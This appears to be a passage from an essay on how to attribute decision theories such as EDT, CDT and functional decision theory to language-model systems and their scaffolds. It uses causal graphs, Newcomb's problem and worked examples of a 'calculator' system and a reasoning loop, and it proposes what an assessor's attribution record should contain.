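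Kenton and colleagues show that the number of agents in a system can depend on how finely we describe it. In an actor-critic system, a design used in reinforcement learning, the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents with different aims, but a coarser graph that leaves out the ratings contains a single agent that pursues reward. They accept both graphs as accurate. They reject a third graph, with the critic as the only agent, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Someone who studied only the calculator's forecaster could make the same mistake, because the forecaster may aim only at accuracy even though the calculator as a whole pursues money.

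Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat that goes on working in the same way after someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. By their definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. The same applies to the line with `max`. If higher scores came to mean worse options, it would still pick the highest until a programmer intervened.

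They say that policies learned by reinforcement learning usually aren't agents after training either, because they no longer adapt. A language model's weights are also fixed during use, but it can read about a change in its prompt, so whether it adapts has to be tested. The calculator as a whole should adapt. If its prompt says a coin flip decides whether the box is filled, an accurate model forecasts a 0.5 chance that the box is full for either action, and the code takes both boxes.

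The definition identifies agents, not their decision theories. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm also misclassifies an agent's decision as a chance event. The agent's action has no effect on its own payoff, but its decision rule does, because a second agent responds to that rule. In Newcomb's problem, whether the box contains the million dollars depends on the decision rule in much the same way, so the algorithm can miss a one-boxer's reason for acting.

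### Adding code and weights to the graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives the decision rule its own variable in a causal graph. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the action and the predictor's forecast. An EDT agent treats its action as evidence about the rule, and therefore about the forecast. A CDT agent intervenes on its action, which cuts the link between the rule and the action. An agent that follows functional decision theory sets the rule itself, which changes both the action and the forecast.

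For a hybrid system, we can extend the graph by adding what determines the rule:

```
code, prompt, weights  →  decision rule
decision rule          →  action
decision rule          →  forecast
action, forecast       →  payoff
```

An assessor can then change one of the causes and observe what happens to the action. The crossed experiments in the section on testing do this by swapping models and selection rules. For the two systems here, we would expect these results:

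| Change | Calculator | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a model with the opposite leaning that forecasts equally well | Still one box | Two boxes |
| Have the prompt say that a device made the choice after the prediction | Two boxes | No forecast prompt to change |
| Delete the formula and execute the model's own answer | Two boxes | No formula to delete |
| Change both probabilities to 0.5 before the comparison | Two boxes | Two boxes, if the arithmetic causes the choice |

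The two systems made the same choice using the same formula, but the loop's decision theory depends almost entirely on its weights. The calculator's decision theory depends on its prompt and formula, and the model matters only as a source of accurate forecasts.

The graph also shows why a predictor fails if it reruns the calculator's model in a plain loop, without the formula. The predictor sees the model choose two boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The calculator then takes only that box and gets nothing. The 90% accuracy given in the problem statement would not hold for this system.

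The timing of a change also matters. If an assessor forces the calculator to take both boxes in a single run, the forecast stays the same, but if the assessor edits the code before the predictor reads it, the forecast can change too. A log should therefore record when each change took effect.

It should also record how many copies changed. When an operator edits the harness on one server, copies on other servers stay the same, which matches the ordinary causal model. In functional decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if the program's output were different everywhere. According to the paper, nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to learn the effects of such a logical change from observation and experiment. Updating every copy at once comes closer to a logical change, but it is still an ordinary physical one.

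Some parts of a scaffold don't have an obvious place in the graph. In a comment on zac_kenton's 2022 forum post *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey says that the causal definition works well when variables divide neatly into events and the mechanisms that govern them. A fixed forecast prompt is part of the mechanism, but a prompt that another model call writes afresh for each problem is also an event within the run. An assessor has to decide which way to treat such a prompt before intervening.

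### When there may be no determinate answer

Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models are so different from existing minds that there is no fact about how our concepts apply to them, in which case it might be better to revise the concepts. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds a milder view. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, he treats a being with only some of the dispositions typical of belief as a borderline believer. Kenton and colleagues find that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the graph.

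It isn't obvious which entity we should be describing. David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we interact with "quasi-agents", which are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation rather than abstract models or pieces of hardware. The loop keeps one continuous history, so it contains one clear candidate. If the calculator starts a new conversation for each forecast, it creates several short-lived candidates, none of which chooses between one box and two.

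Still, neither system is a good example of indeterminacy. "The calculator follows EDT in Newcomb's problem" and "the calculator's model leans towards CDT" are both true. They seem to conflict only if we don't specify whether we mean the system or the model.

A system can also seem undecided between two decision theories when an observer leaves out part of its state. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), part of an agent's identity can affect a decision only if it is in the model's context at that moment. Suppose a memory file contains the instruction "treat your choice as evidence about what your copies do". The agent might cooperate with a copy on days when the harness retrieves this file and defect on other days. A log of what the harness retrieved would explain the difference.

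The majority vote described earlier is harder to classify. The system's choices follow functional decision theory, although only a quarter of its samples reason that way. Its procedure follows no single theory, because the vote contains no supposition and the samples disagree. Both descriptions are correct, so more testing wouldn't resolve the conflict between them. An assessor should report both, and should distinguish this case from the more common one in which a system's theory is unknown because nobody has tested it.

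### What an attribution should contain

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) defines an agent at a given time as a model's parameters together with the scaffold at that time, and notes that both determine its behaviour. An attribution should therefore start with the exact version of both, including prompts, settings and any stored memory. It should then state the class of problems tested, the theory, and the components on which the result depends. Here is how the entries might look for three systems, with invented version numbers and results:

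| | Calculator | Loop | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Harness 2.1, forecast prompt 4, model of 3 May | Harness 1.0, model of 3 May, high reasoning | Harness 3.2, 101 samples, temperature 1 |
| Class of problems | One choice after a prediction, with payoffs and accuracy stated | The same, in the 40 wordings tested | Newcomb's problem and the smoking case |
| Theory | EDT | EDT or updateful functional theory | Choices fit functional decision theory; no single theory in the procedure |
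| Depends on | Formula, wording of the forecast prompt, accurate forecasts | Weights, instructions, reasoning setting | Number of samples, temperature, mix of reasoning in the samples |

A result for one class of problems may not carry over to another. If the forecasts are right, the calculator's formula will treat a dilemma with a copy the same way as Newcomb's problem. Nothing in the loop makes its model reason the same way in both, so the model needs a separate test on each problem.

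The decision theory entry can name more than one theory if the tests didn't distinguish between them. For the loop, two theories remain possible because the assessor couldn't tell whether the written arithmetic caused the choice.

The last row shows what to retest after a change. If the calculator's operator switches to a new model, it may be enough to check that the new forecasts are accurate and don't shift with the selection rule. The loop's operator would have to repeat the whole assessment.
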